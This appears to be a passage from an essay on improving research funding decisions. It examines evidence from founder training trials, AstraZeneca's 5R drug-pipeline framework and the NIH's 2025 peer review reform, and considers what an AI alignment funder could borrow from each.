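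The method would help less with the assumption that the detector will work on far more capable models. Coali and colleagues acknowledge that their method may be a poor choice when an idea is so new that nobody can collect evidence about it yet, or when there are too many possible scenarios to theorise about. Much conceptual work on alignment has both problems.

Researchers may also have less reason than founders to stop when they see the same warning signs. A founder who persists with a bad idea runs out of money, but a researcher can often still publish a paper.

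A funder's form, with nobody to challenge the answers, would probably have a smaller effect than the training did. Founders in the Milan and Turin follow-up attended eight three-hour sessions over four months, with feedback from an instructor and from one another. Even so, across all four trials, the training raised founders' scores for how scientifically they made decisions by only 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 5.

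A course could still save a worthwhile amount of time. Suppose 100 researchers each plan a six-month project of 120 working days, and all take a 24-hour course first. The course takes 300 working days of their time. If it leads ten more of them to stop halfway, they free 600 days for other work, a net gain of 300 days. This assumes the ten projects should have been stopped, which is much harder to establish in alignment than in a market. However, the researchers would keep the skill for their next projects without repeating the course.

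### AstraZeneca's five questions

Large organisations can also impose set questions on all their projects. AstraZeneca, a British-Swedish drug company, did so in 2011 after its research productivity had been below the industry average for several years.

AstraZeneca based its questions on its own failures. *Lessons learned from the fate of AstraZeneca's drug pipeline* (2014) describes a review of the company's small-molecule drug projects (those based on conventional chemical compounds) from 2005 to 2010. BioCentury's *R is for readout* (2018) reports that AstraZeneca had moved more drugs into late-stage development than the industry average, but that they failed there more often. The main reasons were safety problems, too little evidence that the biological target mattered, no proof that the drug was acting on the target, and a failure to identify the right patients.

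The resulting "5R framework" has five parts, which in plain terms ask:

- *Right target.* Is there good evidence that acting on this part of the body's machinery will affect the disease?
- *Right tissue.* Does enough of the drug reach the place where it has to work?
- *Right safety.* Can patients take an effective dose without serious harm?
- *Right patient.* Can the company identify the people who are most likely to benefit?
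- *Right commercial potential.* Will the drug be enough of an improvement for anyone to pay for it?

The first four closely match the main reasons for failure. The review also named a sixth factor, "the right culture", because the questions are useful only if staff are willing to act on an unwelcome answer.

AstraZeneca counted a drug as a success if it went from being nominated as a development candidate to completing Phase III, the large final trials before a company seeks approval. Its success rate rose from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016. Across the industry, about 9% of the drugs that entered human trials made it through Phase III in the decade to 2020. AstraZeneca's count also includes drugs that failed before human trials, so its 19% was probably more than twice the industry rate. The result is impressive if the questions caused it.

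### Other reasons the success rate may have risen

AstraZeneca's success rate would probably have improved somewhat whatever the company did. Companies tend to reform after unusually bad periods, which are often followed by more ordinary ones. If AstraZeneca had only returned to the industry's usual rate, its success rate would have roughly doubled.

The dates are also a problem, because a drug often takes longer than five years to get from nomination to the end of Phase III. Many of the drugs that finished between 2012 and 2016 must therefore have been nominated before the framework existed. The company could still have used the questions to decide which of these drugs to continue, but not to choose them in the first place.

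AstraZeneca was changing in other ways at the same time. According to Pink Sheet's *AstraZeneca, Firing On All Cylinders, Sets Aggressive R&D Goals*, chief executive Pascal Soriot's strategy included moving several drugs into Phase III trials faster, making more deals with other companies and cutting jobs. Any of these could have altered which drugs reached Phase III and how well they did.

AstraZeneca may also have been choosing easier projects, because a company that asks for strong evidence about a target will tend to favour targets that others have already studied. BioCentury praises the company's openness in publishing its figures, but notes that they cover well-established targets and conventional types of drug. It suggests that a better test would be whether the framework can speed up work on new biology.

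A higher success rate does not necessarily mean more drugs, either. A company that nominates 100 candidates and succeeds with 4% of them gets four drugs. If it nominates only 20 and succeeds with 19%, it also gets about four. It saves the cost of 80 candidates, but patients get no more drugs, and they are worse off if one of the 80 would have been a breakthrough.

How well chance could explain the rise depends on the number of drugs. With 25 drugs in each period, a rise from one success to five would happen about one time in ten if the true success rate had not changed. With 100 in each period, a rise from four to 19 would happen about one time in 1,000.

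AstraZeneca made the assessment itself. The Pharma Letter's *AstraZeneca boasts of quadrupling of R&D productivity at biotech unit* (2018) describes the report as written in-house, and BioCentury's *AstraZeneca says 5R framework increased productivity* (2018) identifies Menelas Pangalos, the head of the unit being assessed, as the report's leader. People are rarely the harshest critics of their own reforms, and a company that had seen no improvement would have had little reason to publish.

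*A new look at R&D productivity*, by the health data and consulting company IQVIA, reports signs of improvement across the drug industry, including a change in the trend for launches of new drugs since 2017. That improvement came too late to explain AstraZeneca's figures for 2012–2016, but it means that a further rise in the company's figures would be weak evidence that its questions helped.

The framework probably helped, because it made project teams look for evidence on known causes of failure before they reached the most expensive trials. But the rise from 4% to 19% doesn't show how much it helped.

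An alignment funder could borrow AstraZeneca's method of writing the questions more easily than its result. AstraZeneca had years of finished projects and a final test that regulators take seriously. Alignment has neither, but a funder could still review its past grants and record why some changed nothing. Perhaps no developer used the tool, another team published first, or the finding didn't hold in the next generation of models. These problems all show up within a year or two, and each suggests a question for future applicants. The review would miss safety methods that fail only in more capable systems.

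### New review criteria at the NIH

Research funders change their application forms often but seldom measure the effect. The NIH has at least begun to do so. For most research project grants with application deadlines from 25 January 2025, it regrouped its five review criteria into three, which NIH's *Simplified Peer Review Framework* sets out:

- *Importance of the research.* Reviewers combine significance and innovation in one score from 1 to 9, where 1 is best.
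- *Rigour and feasibility.* Reviewers score the methods on the same scale.
- *Expertise and resources.* Reviewers decide only whether these are sufficient for the project, and explain any gaps.

Applicants still write the same research plan, so the reform is a test of a new scoring sheet rather than of new questions for researchers. The NIH hoped that reviewers would pay less attention to an applicant's general reputation. According to *Recent Developments in NIH Peer Review* (Jacobson, 2026), the agency also worried that reviewers avoided risk and gave too much weight to methods and too little to importance. For the first time, it told reviewers how to weight the criteria. A project's overall score can't be better than its score for importance.

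Jacobson, acting director of the NIH's Center for Scientific Review, compared about 10,600 applications under the old criteria with about 10,500 from the first round under the new ones. Under the old criteria, an extra point for methods moved the overall score by 0.63 points when the other scores stayed the same, and an extra point for both significance and innovation moved it by 0.37. Under the new criteria, an extra point for rigour moved it by 0.54 and an extra point for importance moved it by 0.47.

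Reviewers therefore followed the new instructions straight away. They gave these scores before their panels met, so discussion may have changed some of the scores. The figures also don't show whether the NIH now funds better research. NIH's *Learn What Reviewers Say About Implementing the Simplified Review Framework* (2026) adds excerpts from interviews with review panel chairs, but a chair can only report how the reviewing went.

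The NIH plans to evaluate the new framework further, but it will have trouble isolating the framework's effect. By June 2025 it had moved all its peer review into one centre. That autumn it cancelled hundreds of meetings because of a 43-day government shutdown, and under the emergency rules that followed, panels discussed only about a third of applications. From January 2026 it also changed how its institutes make funding decisions (NIH, *Progress on Implementation of the Simplified Review Framework*, 2025). If grants from 2026 turn out better or worse than earlier ones, any of these changes could be the cause. The NIH could have avoided much of this problem by letting a random half of its panels keep the old criteria for a few rounds.

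Even a perfect evaluation might find little, because changing the weights of two scores has only a small effect on accuracy. If the scores for importance and rigour are independent and equally spread out, with predictive validities of 0.2 and 0.1, the NIH's change of weights would raise the validity of the combined score from about 0.19 to 0.21. A funder that accepts the top tenth of proposals would gain less than 0.04 standard deviations in the average value of its projects. If rigour is the better predictor instead, the combined validity would stay at about 0.22.

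Reviewers for an alignment funder would probably follow new instructions just as readily. But giving importance more weight would mean relying more on guesses about future AI systems and less on rigour, much of which reviewers can check from the proposal. The funder would gain more from a better way of judging importance, such as asking AI developers whether they would use the result.
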